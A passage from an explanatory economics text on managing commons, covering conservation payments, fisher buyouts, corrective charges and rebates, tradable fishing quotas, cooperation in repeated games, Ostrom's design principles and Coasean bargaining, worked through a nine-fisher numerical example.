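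Local satellite images cannot fully determine whether leakage occurred, for the same reason that the Mexican comparison probably missed some clearing. Many of the trees felled in this part of Uganda are sold nationally as timber and charcoal. If a few dozen villages sell less, dealers may buy more from villages far outside the area the images cover.

Paying owners to conserve forest saves little where they would have cleared little anyway, even if the payments sharply reduce clearing on enrolled land. Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims (2012), in *Forest Conservation and Slippage*, estimate that Mexico's national payments halved deforestation on enrolled land. But owners would have cleared only 0.8 per cent of that land a year without the payments, so the government had to pay for 250 hectares to save one hectare a year. In Uganda, where forests were disappearing several times faster, a payment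 was much more likely to change what an owner did.

In *Incentives are effective but insufficient to halt smallholder deforestation*, Charoud, Corbera and colleagues (2026) studied two schemes in Guaviare, a department in the Colombian Amazon. One is a government programme that pays families about 570 to 850 euros a year, mostly for large forests under less pressure. The other was a charity's project on the farming frontier that combined payments with help planning farms and planting trees in pastures. Together the schemes had almost 29,000 hectares of forest under contract and prevented the loss of about 1,400 hectares. The frontier project had the larger yearly effect.

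The Colombian families chose whether to join, so the study had to compare them with similar families outside the schemes, which gives weaker evidence than a lottery would. The researchers counted clearing on all the land participants had registered, to catch owners who protected one part of a farm and cleared another. They concluded that payments alone could not stop deforestation in Guaviare. Clearing there rose sharply after the 2016 peace accords, when the main guerrilla groups disbanded and ranchers and other land-grabbers moved into areas the state did not control. Paying families has little effect on land-grabbers from outside. Charoud and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, describe the national effects in Mexico and Costa Rica as positive but modest, and local results as ranging from very good to harmful.

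Supporters of these payments cite Costa Rica most often, because it has reversed its deforestation. *Large-Scale Forest Restoration Accompanied by Biodiversity Recovery* (2026) used sound recordings to track the return of wildlife to land in the national scheme. The results suggest that the scheme helped, especially where forest was regrowing by itself. But the study could not directly test what would have happened without the payments, and Costa Rica also introduced other forest policies.

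### When the payments stop

Few donors promise to pay forever, and because the payments are conditional, owners can be expected to start clearing again when the money ends. How much this matters depends on whether they also catch up on the clearing they postponed. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) re-examined the Ugandan villages using satellite images from December 2016, three years after the last payments.

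Former recipients had resumed clearing, at a slightly lower rate than owners in the comparison villages. They had not caught up, so the forest saved during the two years of payments was still there. Given this pattern, the programme's benefits are about 15 times its costs. They would have been only twice the costs if owners had caught up within four years, and less than the costs if they had rushed to clear as soon as the payments stopped. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (2023) studied 268 former recipients and other owners in the same area, and similarly found that four years after the scheme ended, recipients cleared as much as anyone else but had kept their earlier gains.

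Some critics fear a worse outcome, in which people who used to protect nature out of conviction come to expect payment and stop when the money runs out. Vorlaufer and colleagues looked for this effect in Uganda and did not find it (*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, 2023).

If owners went on fully protecting their forests after a donor's payments ended, they might well have protected them without the scheme, in which case the money bought nothing. Where payments do change behaviour, a budget cut puts forests at risk. Funding for Mexico's scheme fell from more than $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017, and the area that owners enrolled or renewed fell from almost 600,000 hectares to less than 170,000.

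### Buying out fishers

Ugandan forest owners each control their own trees, whereas fishers share one stock. So when a donor pays some fishers to stop, the others fish more.

Suppose a charity buys out some of the nine fishers and nobody may replace them. If five fishers remain, they work 100 boat-days between them, and if three remain, they work 90. Effort falls to 60 only when one fisher is left. Under open access, newcomers would undo the buyout completely.

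Fishers who foresee the effect of the buyout will also ask for more than the 144 they earn now. If four are meant to leave, any one of them could refuse to sell and earn about 294 as one of six. If eight are meant to leave, any one of them could refuse and earn 1,600 as one of two. The table gives the lowest payments for one season that would persuade all the fishers who are meant to leave to do so.

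| Fishers bought out | Total effort | Joint profit of those left | Payment to each seller | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 1,296 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 2,000 | 294 | 1,176 |
| 6 | 90 | 2,700 | 576 | 3,456 |
| 8 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

In every case, the charity pays more than the rise in joint profit, and the fishers who stay receive that rise as a windfall. The buyout can still be worthwhile to a donor who values the fish for other reasons, but it is an expensive way to help the fishers. These prices also assume that nobody has bought a boat hoping to sell it to the charity, as owners do when they expect a government buyback.

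Paying all nine fishers to fish less costs half as much as buying out eight of them. If the charity offers each fisher a binding contract to work no more than 6⅔ boat-days, and eight have signed, the ninth can earn 1,111 by refusing or 400, before any payment, by signing. He will therefore want 711 to sign. If every fisher reasons this way, the charity pays 6,400 in total. The price is high because each fisher who agrees to fish less makes refusing more profitable for the next.

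The charity can avoid that cost by making the contracts void unless all nine sign. A fisher who refuses then gets 144 instead of 400, so he should sign even if the charity pays him nothing. But the condition gives each fisher a veto, so the last to sign can demand a large payment. Economists call someone who does this a hold-out. If two fishers try it at once, the deal may collapse.

The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, combined a buyout with a wider restriction in central California. In 2006 it began buying permits and boats from fishers who trawled, dragging heavy nets along the sea floor. The charity and the sellers planned together to close about 3.8 million acres of sea to trawling, and the federal government put the closures into effect. The closures also applied to trawler owners who had not sold, so they could not expand into the protected areas. The charity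 later leased permits to fishers who agreed to use less damaging gear, such as traps and hooks. A limit on the number of permits kept newcomers out, which a buyer of boats in an open fishery could not have arranged alone.

### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Leakage through markets is easiest to see with fossil fuels. Suppose some countries agree to extract less oil and coal to protect the climate. The price rises, so other countries extract more. If each rise of 1 in the price leads the others to produce s more units and leads buyers to use d fewer, then for every unit the group leaves in the ground, other countries extract

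s/(s + d)

units more. When producers and buyers respond equally strongly, half of the group's effort is lost. Burning less has the opposite effect on the price but a similar result, because cheaper fuel encourages other countries to burn more.

To avoid this, Bård Harstad proposed in *Buy Coal!* (2012) that the group buy foreign deposits that are barely worth extracting and leave them untouched. If fuel sells for 60, a deposit that costs 59 to extract earns its owner only 1 per unit, and one that costs 65 earns nothing. Only the output of deposits like these would change if the price moved a little, so once the group owns them, the other countries' output no longer responds to small price changes. In the formula, s is then zero, and the group can cut its own extraction without leakage. Harstad shows that trade in deposits can then lead to the efficient outcome, even though some countries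 never join the group.

His result requires that a buyer can keep a deposit closed permanently, whoever governs the country. It also applies better to coal than to fish, because a coal seam stays in place and has its own extraction cost, whereas nobody can buy just the fish that are hardest to catch and leave the rest to others.

Even a single owner and a single buyer may fail to agree in time. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2016) considers a forest whose owner wants to cut it down and a buyer who would gain more from keeping it. If the owner expects to sell soon, he leaves the trees standing. But the buyer then enjoys the forest for free and has no reason to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner gives up and cuts down the trees.

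Suppose a forest's timber is worth 100 to its owner, the standing forest is worth 10 a year to a charity, and both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Keeping the forest for ever is then worth 200 to the charity, and a price of 150 would split the gain equally. The owner will wait only if the charity buys at a rate of at least 10 per cent a year. The charity will pay only if the owner would otherwise fell the forest at a rate of at least 15 per cent a year. When both rates are at these levels, neither side gains by acting sooner or later, and the forest has a 60 per cent chance of being felled before the charity buys it, even though it is worth twice as much standing as felled.

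## Do charges and quotas prevent over-use, and who gains from them?

When a charity buys out fishers or buys coal deposits, the people who want less extraction pay for it, whereas a corrective charge makes the people who extract pay. This charge, also called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou, is levied on each unit of effort or catch and equals its external cost.

The correct charge in the bay is 53⅓ per boat-day. An extra boat-day costs the other eight fishers 1 for each boat-day they work, and at the efficient total of 60 boat-days they work 53⅓ between them. At the equilibrium of 108 they work 96, so an extra boat-day costs them 96, but a charge that high would cut total effort to about 22 boat-days, far below the efficient level.

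With a charge of c per boat-day, a fisher stops adding effort when 120 − c − E − e is zero. Nine identical fishers then work 0.9 × (120 − c) boat-days in total, or 60 when c is 53⅓.

The government then collects 3,200 of the 3,600 profit, which leaves each fisher with about 44 instead of the original 144. As Stavins points out, such a tax is efficient because it transfers the resource rent to the government instead of wasting it. But the payment is a real cost to the fishers, who have good reason to oppose the tax unless they get some of the money back.

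### Who gets the money

The government needs to return only 896 of the 3,200, or 28 per cent, to leave the nine fishers as well off as before. The remaining 2,304 equals the profit that was previously lost to over-fishing.

If the government returns all the money in equal shares, each fisher gets back a ninth of whatever he pays. A charge of 53⅓ then costs him only about 47, and total effort settles at 65 boat-days. To bring effort down to 60, the charge has to rise to 60, since eight ninths of 60 is 53⅓. Each fisher then pays 400, receives 400 and keeps his full profit of 400. Alternatively, the government could leave the charge at 53⅓ and promise each fisher a fixed payment of 356, regardless of how much it collects.

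| | Total effort | Income per fisher | Kept by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 108 | 144 | 0 |
| Charge of 53⅓, no rebate | 60 | 44 | 3,200 |
| Charge of 60, returned in equal shares | 60 | 400 | 0 |

The charge protects the fish whether or not fishers get the money back, and the rebate determines who gains. This is easier to see when fishers' costs differ, as in the next table, where one fisher has a cost of 4 and the other eight have a cost of 22. Total effort is again 60 boat-days in every row except the first.

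| | Low-cost fisher | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 784 | 100 |
| Charge of 53⅓, no rebate | 514 | 22 |
| Charge of 60, equal shares | 763 | 391 |
| Charge of 60, shares based on past effort | 1,438 | 326 |

Equal shares nearly quadruple the income of the eight poorer fishers but leave the low-cost fisher slightly worse off than before, so he would probably fight the scheme. If the shares instead match the effort each fisher put in before the charge, everyone gains, though the low-cost fisher gains most.

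A rebate must also go to a fixed list of people. If anyone who took up fishing could claim a share, the rebate would attract newcomers.

### When the charge is too low or too high

Governments rarely know the external cost precisely, so they may set the charge too low or too high. In the bay, even half the correct charge reduces total effort to 84 boat-days and recovers three quarters of the lost profit. Doubling the correct charge leaves only 12 boat-days and a joint profit of 1,296, the same as with no charge.

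A similar risk arises in computing, where many users share servers of different speeds. Each user sends jobs to the servers that will finish them soonest, so the fast servers become congested while slow ones are partly idle. In *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, Kishor and Niyogi (2026) propose a penalty that makes each user count delays on fast servers more heavily. The extra weight is a number β times the server's speed relative to the slowest server's. Users still choose where to send their jobs.

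Kishor and Niyogi prove that, when all users have equally many jobs, the penalty moves work from faster to slower servers. They also show that this does not always reduce total delay. In one of their examples, two users share a server that can handle 8.5 jobs per unit of time and another that can handle 0.6. Without a penalty, total delay is about 0.3 per cent above the minimum. A β of about 0.02 removes this excess, but a β of 0.1 pushes so much work onto the slow server that total delay rises to 2 per cent above the minimum.

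### Charges that help even if the money is wasted

A charge can make every user richer even if the government wastes the revenue. Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, show this for a fixed number of identical users. The charge raises each user's costs, but it also leads the others to extract less, which makes his own effort more productive. His profit rises if the second effect is larger.

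In the bay, revenue per boat-day never rises enough to cover the charge. A charge of 1 per boat-day leads each fisher to work a tenth of a boat-day less. The other eight together cut back by 0.8, which raises revenue per boat-day by 0.8, less than the charge. With more fishers, the increase gets closer to 1 but never reaches it.

A small charge can raise profits only if total output falls as effort rises and the fall becomes less steep (a convex curve). If effort is already so high that output has almost stopped falling, a modest increase in costs can lead users to cut back a great deal. In the nine-fisher example, output instead falls more steeply as effort rises.

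Kotchen and Salant's numerical example uses the same logistic growth of the fish stock but a different catch rule. Doubling effort on a given stock raises the catch by only about 15 per cent, whereas in the bay it doubles the catch. Output peaks when total effort is 1, then falls, and the fall begins to slow at about 4.2. If fishing costs 0.5 per unit of effort, the efficient level is about 0.48 and open access leads to about 7.5. With three or more users, effort is beyond 4.2, so a small charge raises everyone's profit.

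A full corrective charge reduces effort to the efficient level. If fishing itself costs nothing, five users earn 0.17 each without the charge and 0.20 each after paying it, even though the government takes four fifths of the value of the catch. With ten users, each user's profit rises from 0.04 to 0.05.

The result holds only if the returns to extra effort diminish sharply. In this family of models, output can become convex only if doubling effort raises the catch from a given stock by less than about 41 per cent. That may be true of boats crowding around one small shoal, but it is a strong assumption for a whole fishery. The number of users also matters, because if newcomers can enter freely and could earn a fixed amount elsewhere, they will keep coming until the extra profit is gone. The journal version, *A free lunch in the commons* (2011), finds that the result can also hold when users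 plan over many seasons.

The same reasoning applies to rules that raise costs without collecting money, such as a ban on efficient gear. In the bay, a ban that added 53⅓ to the cost of a boat-day would save as many fish as the corrective charge. But the fishers would spend the 3,200 on extra fuel and labour, so nobody could return it to them. Kotchen and Salant show that a government relying on such rules should never cut effort all the way to the efficient level, because the last part of the reduction always costs users more than it gains them.

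### What workers can lose when open access ends

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that workers' pay falls when an open-access resource becomes private property, even though a private owner would limit the number of workers and each would produce more. FAO's *The distributive impact of privatization* gives a simpler proof.

Under open access, a worker's daily pay equals average output. An owner pays only what the last worker adds, which is less than the average when each extra worker reduces everyone else's output.

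Suppose people near the bay differ in what they can earn elsewhere, so that a wage of 12 a day attracts enough workers for 64 boat-days and a wage of 20 attracts enough for 120. Their labour is the only cost of fishing. Under open access, they work 120 boat-days and earn 20 for each. A private owner hires them until another boat-day would add no more to revenue than its wage, and so stops at 64 boat-days and a wage of 12. The value of the catch rises from 2,400 to 4,864, but total wages fall from 2,400 to 768. After counting what the departing workers can earn elsewhere, the workers as a group are 736 worse off. The owner makes 4,096, so he could compensate them in full and still have 3,360 left.

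The workers lose in the same way if the state sells the fishing rights, or imposes a corrective charge, and keeps the money. They avoid the loss only if everyone can earn the same wage elsewhere, no matter how many leave the bay. The nine fishers would lose even then, because each made a profit of 144 before the change.

FAO notes that many traditional communities have lost access to their resources without compensation. By Weitzman's reasoning, such people can be right to oppose a reform even if it makes the economy as a whole richer.

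The result does not hold everywhere. De Meza and Gould (1987) found several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation. In a fishery, one possible reason is that fish become cheaper. Weitzman assumes a fixed price, but the private owner's bay produces twice as many fish, which could lower the price for former fishers who buy their food locally.

### How tradable quotas work

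With tradable quotas, the government decides how much fish the whole fleet may land and divides that amount into shares that fishers can buy and sell. If it gives the quotas away, the fishing industry keeps the rent. If it auctions them, the money goes to the government, much as it would with a corrective charge.

In the bay, the government could set a quota equal to the catch from 60 boat-days and divide that quota equally among the nine fishers. Each would earn 400, as with the fully rebated charge. Quota for one boat-day's catch would be worth 60, because that catch sells for 80 and costs 20 to land.

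Trading quota becomes useful when fishers' costs differ. In the version of the bay with one low-cost fisher, that fisher opposed a limit of 6⅔ boat-days each because it cut his profit from 784 to 507. If he can buy quota, he no longer needs to oppose the limit. Quota for one boat-day is worth 76 to him but only 58 to each of the others. At a price of 67, he buys all of theirs, fishes all 60 boat-days and earns 987. The other eight stay ashore and receive 447 each, 60 more than they would have earned by using their quota. Their crews, who own no quota, lose their work.

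The total catch is the same whoever receives the quotas at the start. Stavins argues that this makes trading schemes politically useful, because legislators can hand out quotas or permits to win support without weakening the limit. In 1990 the US Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide and gave extra permits to power stations in Ohio, where cutting emissions would be expensive. The extra permits won the support of John Glenn, one of the state's senators.

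Weitzman showed in 2002 that a charge on landings can do better than quotas under some kinds of uncertainty about the fish stock. If the stock turns out to be smaller than expected, fishers catch less per trip, and the charge on each landed fish makes many trips unprofitable. A fixed catch limit, by contrast, stays too high until officials revise it.

### Do quotas prevent collapse?

Alaska's halibut fishery is a well-known success for quotas. Regulators had tried to limit the catch by shortening the season, from 125 days in 1975 to two days in 1994. Owners responded with more boats, and crews worked through the 48 hours, with many injuries and some deaths. The fleet still exceeded its catch limit in two years out of three. According to Stavins, the season grew to more than 200 days after tradable quotas began in 1995, and the accidental catch of other species fell by 80 per cent. By 1999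 there were 10 per cent fewer boats, and the catch was worth 34 per cent more. These figures compare one fishery before and after a reform, so other causes may explain some of the change.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries worldwide that had tradable quotas or something similar by 2003 with about 11,000 that did not. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its yearly catch was below a tenth of its past record. By 2003, the share of fisheries that had collapsed was about half as large among those with quotas as among the rest.

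Governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for quotas, so Costello and colleagues also matched quota fisheries with non-quota fisheries in the same region or of a similar species. Among fisheries without quotas, the share in collapse rose by about half a percentage point a year. Quotas roughly cancelled this rise. They estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003, instead of about 27 per cent.

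Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, argue that the comparison of quota fisheries with others mixes the effect of dividing up the catch with the effect of limiting it, because quotas come with a limit on the total catch and many of the other fisheries had none. To isolate the effect of dividing up the catch, researchers would have to compare quota fisheries with others that also had a catch limit.

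Nowlis and van Benthem also question a related finding that catches tripled in the two decades after quotas began, following an initial cut of only about 20 per cent. Standard models do not produce such a large recovery in a typical fishery. In the bay, even moving from open access to the efficient level only doubles the catch. They suggest that governments often improved catch reporting when they introduced quotas, so previously unrecorded fish began to appear in the statistics.

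Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, used data on more than 800 species over 50 years. They found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the others, which could bias a simple comparison. To reduce this bias, they accounted for other changes over time. They also used data on which countries had adopted quotas for things such as water, hunting or pollution, because those quotas suggest a general preference for this kind of policy rather than a response to the state of the fish.

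The main estimate is that quotas lower the probability of collapse by 7 to 8 per cent on average. The reduction takes about a decade to appear, then grows to 11 per cent after 20 years. It is larger for tradable than for non-tradable quotas, for fast-growing species, and in countries that protect ownership well.

Most of this evidence comes from catches, which do not measure the stock directly. Isaksen and Richter found a similar pattern in the few fisheries with direct stock estimates, but it was not statistically significant. Several earlier studies they review found that quotas had no clear effect on average stock size, although they seemed to make catches steadier. One later study found that quotas helped overfished stocks but made no difference to healthy ones, which may explain why the average effect is unclear.

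Firm catch limits can rebuild fish stocks by themselves. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, studied American rules that require managers to rebuild depleted fish populations. The populations grew by 52 per cent relative to an estimate, based on similar European fisheries, of what would have happened without the rules. Catches and revenue returned to at least their earlier levels. The evidence for limiting the catch is therefore stronger than the evidence that tradable shares add much protection. The case for trading rests more on lowering costs and ending the race to catch fish first.

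### Who keeps the rent from free quotas

Free quotas can make their first owners rich. Suppose each of the nine fishers receives a permanent quota that earns 400 a year. If the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, a fisher can sell his quota for 8,000. A newcomer who pays that price earns 400 a year but gives up 400 a year in interest, so he gains nothing from the bay's rent. If the government later taxes away all the rent, the newcomer loses his 8,000, but the seller keeps the money. This makes free quotas hard to reverse, even if voters come to think they were unfair.

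Free quotas can also worsen over-fishing before they are introduced if they will go to whoever has fished most. Suppose the nine fishers learn that next season's quotas, worth 3,600, will be allocated according to this season's effort. Each fishes more to secure a larger quota, so total effort this season rises from 108 to about 130 boat-days, and the fishers lose about 1,300 on the fishing itself. The government can avoid this by basing quotas on records from before anyone knew about the plan, although users may still spend money on lobbying for a larger share. *Method to analyse welfare effect of transferable quotas in an open economy* (2022) cites several studies in which such competition for free quotas makes them less efficient.

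Trading tends to leave quotas with fewer owners, as when the low-cost fisher bought out the other eight. Isaksen and Richter note that many people dislike this, although a small number of owners may find it easier to cooperate. People who fish with quota rented from an absent owner may also care less about the future of the stock.

Governments can limit the concentration of quotas without giving up all their benefits. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) studied Norwegian coastal fisheries where fishers could transfer their individual quotas only under tight restrictions. The quotas raised productivity and the prices of some of the main species, compared with a similar group under different management. Fishers with a guaranteed share can wait for good weather or a better price, even if they cannot easily sell the share itself.

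### Are tradable quotas private property?

In *The Tragedy of the Commons and the Myth of a Private Property Solution* (2007), the American legal scholar Amy Sinden classes tradable quotas and pollution permits as government regulation, although many supporters describe tradable quotas as a way of privatising the commons. She argues that the central issue in environmental policy is how much people may take or pollute. A market determines how many televisions a country produces, but under a quota scheme the government decides how many fish the fleet may catch, and the market determines only who catches them.

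She argues that private property solves the problem only if each owner's piece of the resource is separate enough that his actions affect no one else, or if neighbours can bargain cheaply over any effects. A fishery meets neither condition when fish swim from one owner's water to another's.

Sinden is right about who sets the limit, but quotas can change what fishers want that limit to be. If each of the nine fishers has a permanent ninth of the catch, they all want the total that maximises their joint profit, which is 60 boat-days. Nowlis and van Benthem describe a proposal to use this by setting the limit at whatever level makes the quotas most valuable in the market, so that the market helps decide how much to catch. But quota prices reflect only the profits of fishing, so they leave out harm to seabirds or to people who fish for food without a quota. A quota is also worth little if the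 government doesn't stop others from exceeding theirs, which fits Isaksen and Richter's finding that quotas work better where ownership is secure.

### Charges in Iceland, Norway and Canada

A government can use quotas to limit the catch and a separate charge to collect some of the rent. Iceland gave out its main fishing quotas free in the 1980s, mostly according to past catches, and now charges a fee on each kilo landed, meant to take about a third of the estimated profit on each species. In the bay, with quotas holding effort at 60 boat-days, a fee of a third of the profit would raise 1,200 and leave each fisher 267, more than the 144 he earned from over-fishing.

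Profit is harder to estimate in practice. In October 2026 Guðmundur Kristjánsson, who runs the large Icelandic fishing company Brim, said that the fees had fallen since 2025 (Gunnarsson 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). He complained that a complicated formula made them so unpredictable that nobody dared to invest in fishing any more. His company pays the fees, so he has an interest in the argument, but any fee that follows profits will rise and fall with them.

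In 2023 Norway introduced a 25 per cent tax on the resource rent from raising salmon and trout in the sea, on top of ordinary company tax, after first proposing 40 per cent. The tax is on profit after costs, so it should have little effect on how many fish a company raises, for the same reason that a profit tax did not change effort in the bay. It therefore does little about sea lice, parasites that spread from the farms to wild salmon. Norway deals with the lice separately, by allowing less farming along stretches of coast where they do too much harm.

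Canada tried a charge with a rebate on a much larger commons, the atmosphere. From 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned most of the money to households there. The rebate depended mainly on province and family size, not on how much fuel a household burned. In the last year of the scheme, when the charge was 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, a household that cut its emissions by a tonne saved 80 dollars and kept its whole rebate. Because millions of households shared the money, the charge did not have to be raised to make up for the rebate, unlike the charge on the nine fishers.

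Despite the rebate, opponents campaigned against the charge for years, and Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. A separate carbon charge on large industrial emitters stayed in place. Households received their last rebate later that month. Drivers had paid the charge every time they filled up but received the rebate only four times a year.

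## When can users hold one another to restraint?

Charges and quotas need a government that can count boats or fish and make people pay. Many commons have no such government, so the users have to rely on each other. It helps that they use the same commons repeatedly, which the calculations so far have mostly left out. The nine fishers will be back in the same bay next season, so each can make his restraint then depend on what the others did this season.

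### The threat of next season

Suppose the nine agree to work 6⅔ boat-days each, and to go back to 12 each for good if anyone exceeds his limit. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A fisher who keeps the agreement earns 400 every season. One who breaks it earns 1,111 once and 144 in each season after that. If d is what 1 earned next season is worth to him now, keeping the agreement pays when

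400/(1 − d) ≥ 1,111 + 144 × d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 0.74.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, d, the weight a fisher gives next season's income relative to this season's, is about 0.95, and the agreement holds easily. But if he sees a one in four chance that he will retire or sell his boat before next season, his d drops to about 0.71, and he does better by cheating. The threat of retaliation fails altogether if everyone knows which season will be the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that season, so a fisher who cheats in the season before loses nothing later, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first season.

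*Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that people in laboratory experiments tend to cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when another round is more likely.

Less ambitious agreements are easier to keep. If the nine settle for 90 boat-days in total, each earns 300 and a cheat can earn only 400, so a d of 0.39 is enough. Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because fishing 12 boat-days each in every season is still an equilibrium.

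The next table shows how patient users must be for the efficient agreement to hold when the group is larger or smaller, or when cheating is harder to detect.

| Users and monitoring | Lowest d that sustains 60 boat-days |
|---|---|
| Two fishers, cheating seen at once | 0.53 |
| Nine fishers, cheating seen at once | 0.74 |
| Nine fishers, cheating seen after two seasons | 0.86 |
| Nine fishers, one in ten chance each season of catching a cheat | 0.97 |
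| 100 fishers, cheating seen at once | 0.96 |

Large groups struggle to restrain their members because each member's share of the efficient profit is small. With 100 fishers, each share is 36 a season, while a fisher who cheats can earn 918.

When fishers can't see each other's effort, they may mistake a poor season caused by the weather for cheating. Under a grim trigger, one such mistake ends the agreement for good. The fishers could instead return to 12 boat-days for a few seasons and then resume the agreement. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, three seasons would be slightly too short to deter cheating, but four would be enough.

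Newcomers are harder to deal with. Under open access, the nine fishers' restraint only attracts more of them. Threatening to go back to 12 boat-days each would not keep them out, since a boat-day would still earn 12 above its cost.

Carrying out the threat also hurts the eight fishers who kept the agreement, because going back to 108 boat-days costs each of them 256 a season and depletes the stock. Once somebody has cheated, all nine would do better to forgive him and start again, and a fisher who expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat. A fine avoids this problem because only the cheat pays it. In the bay, a fine just above 711 would deter cheating if the others always caught the cheat, but it would have to be about 7,100 if they caught him one time in ten.

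### Rules that users write for themselves

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom described an older view in which markets were best for private goods and "the" government had to impose rules and taxes for everything else. Her own work was largely about groups that fitted neither description. In 1990 she compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and proposed eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

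1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. A first offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.
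6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger organisations.

One of Ostrom's main cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its people owned their hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pasture. In 1483 they signed an agreement that kept outsiders off the pasture, even those who bought land in the village. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The villagers voted on the rules, and a local official could fine anyone who sent too many cows and keep half the fine.

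Monitoring took the village almost no extra work. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together and made cheese from the milk. Each family's share of the cheese depended on how many cows it had sent, so somebody had to count the cows at the start of the summer anyway.

Törbel's winter-feeding rule limited the total herd without making families more equal. Each cow a family sent to the common needed winter hay from the family's own land, so families with more meadow could send more cows. Hardin's herdsman, by contrast, could add animals as long as the common fed them.

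*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that tested the principles and found them well supported. According to the Resilience Alliance's summary, the review also proposed splitting three of the principles in two, separating the boundaries of the group from those of the resource, the fit with local conditions from the balance between costs and benefits, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. The last distinction matters because a village can strictly control who fishes and still not notice that the fish are disappearing.

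Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) later compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that clear membership mattered most where the resource moves around, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more where it stays put. Rules that fitted local conditions, and a fair proportion between what users contributed and what they took, were associated with success in all three kinds of commons.

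Most of this evidence comes from case studies, which cannot fully separate cause from effect. Good rules may protect a pasture, but a village with a healthy pasture and few quarrels may also find it easier to keep good rules. Experiments can help because researchers can vary one rule at a time.

### Talking, fining and gossip

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. A group would earn the most from the shared investment by putting in 36 tokens. At the equilibrium, it would put in 64 and earn about 40 per cent of that maximum.

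When each player had 25 tokens and nobody could talk, groups earned only 21 per cent of the maximum. Groups that could talk before every round earned 73 per cent, although nothing forced them to keep their agreements. Groups that could not talk, but whose players could pay a fee to fine one another, earned 37 per cent before subtracting the fees and fines and 9 per cent afterwards. Some players used fines to take revenge on people who had fined them.

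Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best, earning 93 per cent of the maximum, or 90 per cent after paying for the fines. They had agreed on what each member should do, so the reason for a fine was clear and they rarely needed one. Groups willing to adopt fines may also have been more cooperative from the start.

Talking only to one's partners has a different effect from talking to everyone who shares the resource. In the experiments on catch-sharing partnerships, talking within a small group led its members to work harder against the other groups.

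People can also penalise a cheat without fines, by refusing to help him in other matters. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested this in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (2002), with 114 students in groups of six. In one game, each student could put 2.50 German marks into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the six. Each contribution returned only 0.83 marks to the person who made it. In the other game, a student could give up 2.50 marks so that one other student received 4. The students used false names throughout, but everybody could see what each name had done before.

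Nine groups played eight consecutive rounds of the pool game, and their contributions fell steadily. Ten other groups alternated between the pool game and a game in which students could help one another, and their contributions stayed high. Students were more likely to refuse help to someone who had refused to pay into the pool in the previous round. Refusing help saved a student 2.50 marks, whereas punishing someone in the experiments with fines cost money.

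The last four rounds were all pool games. Contributions dropped in the groups that knew this, while groups that thought the helping game might return kept contributing. As with the fishers, restraint depended on what might happen later.

Reputation can work alongside penalties. The Max Planck Society reports on a 2006 study in which people could build a reputation and punish free riders. They punished rarely and saved punishment for the worst offenders. But reputation works only if people know who did what, and if a cheat needs his neighbours for something else. The crew of a trawler from a distant port may not need the local fishers for anything.

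### Paying each other to hold back

Users who cannot punish each other may still be able to pay each other to show restraint. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can reach the best outcome by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops.

Suppose the rancher earns 12x − x² from x cattle and the farmer loses x². The rancher would keep 6 cattle and earn 36, and the farmer would lose 36. With 3 cattle, the rancher would earn 27 and the farmer would lose 9. The smaller herd costs the rancher 9 and saves the farmer 27, so both are better off if the farmer pays the rancher between 9 and 27 to keep it. If the law instead gives the farmer the right to keep cattle out, the rancher pays for permission and they still end up with 3 cattle, but the farmer is much richer.

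Coase did not say exactly how people should bargain. In 1994 Hal Varian, an American economist, proposed a procedure, which he called the compensation mechanism. It suits cases where the users know how much harm they do each other but the government does not. In the example it has two stages:

1. The farmer names the charge that the rancher will pay for each animal. At the same time, the rancher names the compensation that the farmer will receive for each animal. The rancher pays a small penalty if the two numbers differ.
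2. The rancher decides how many cattle to keep.

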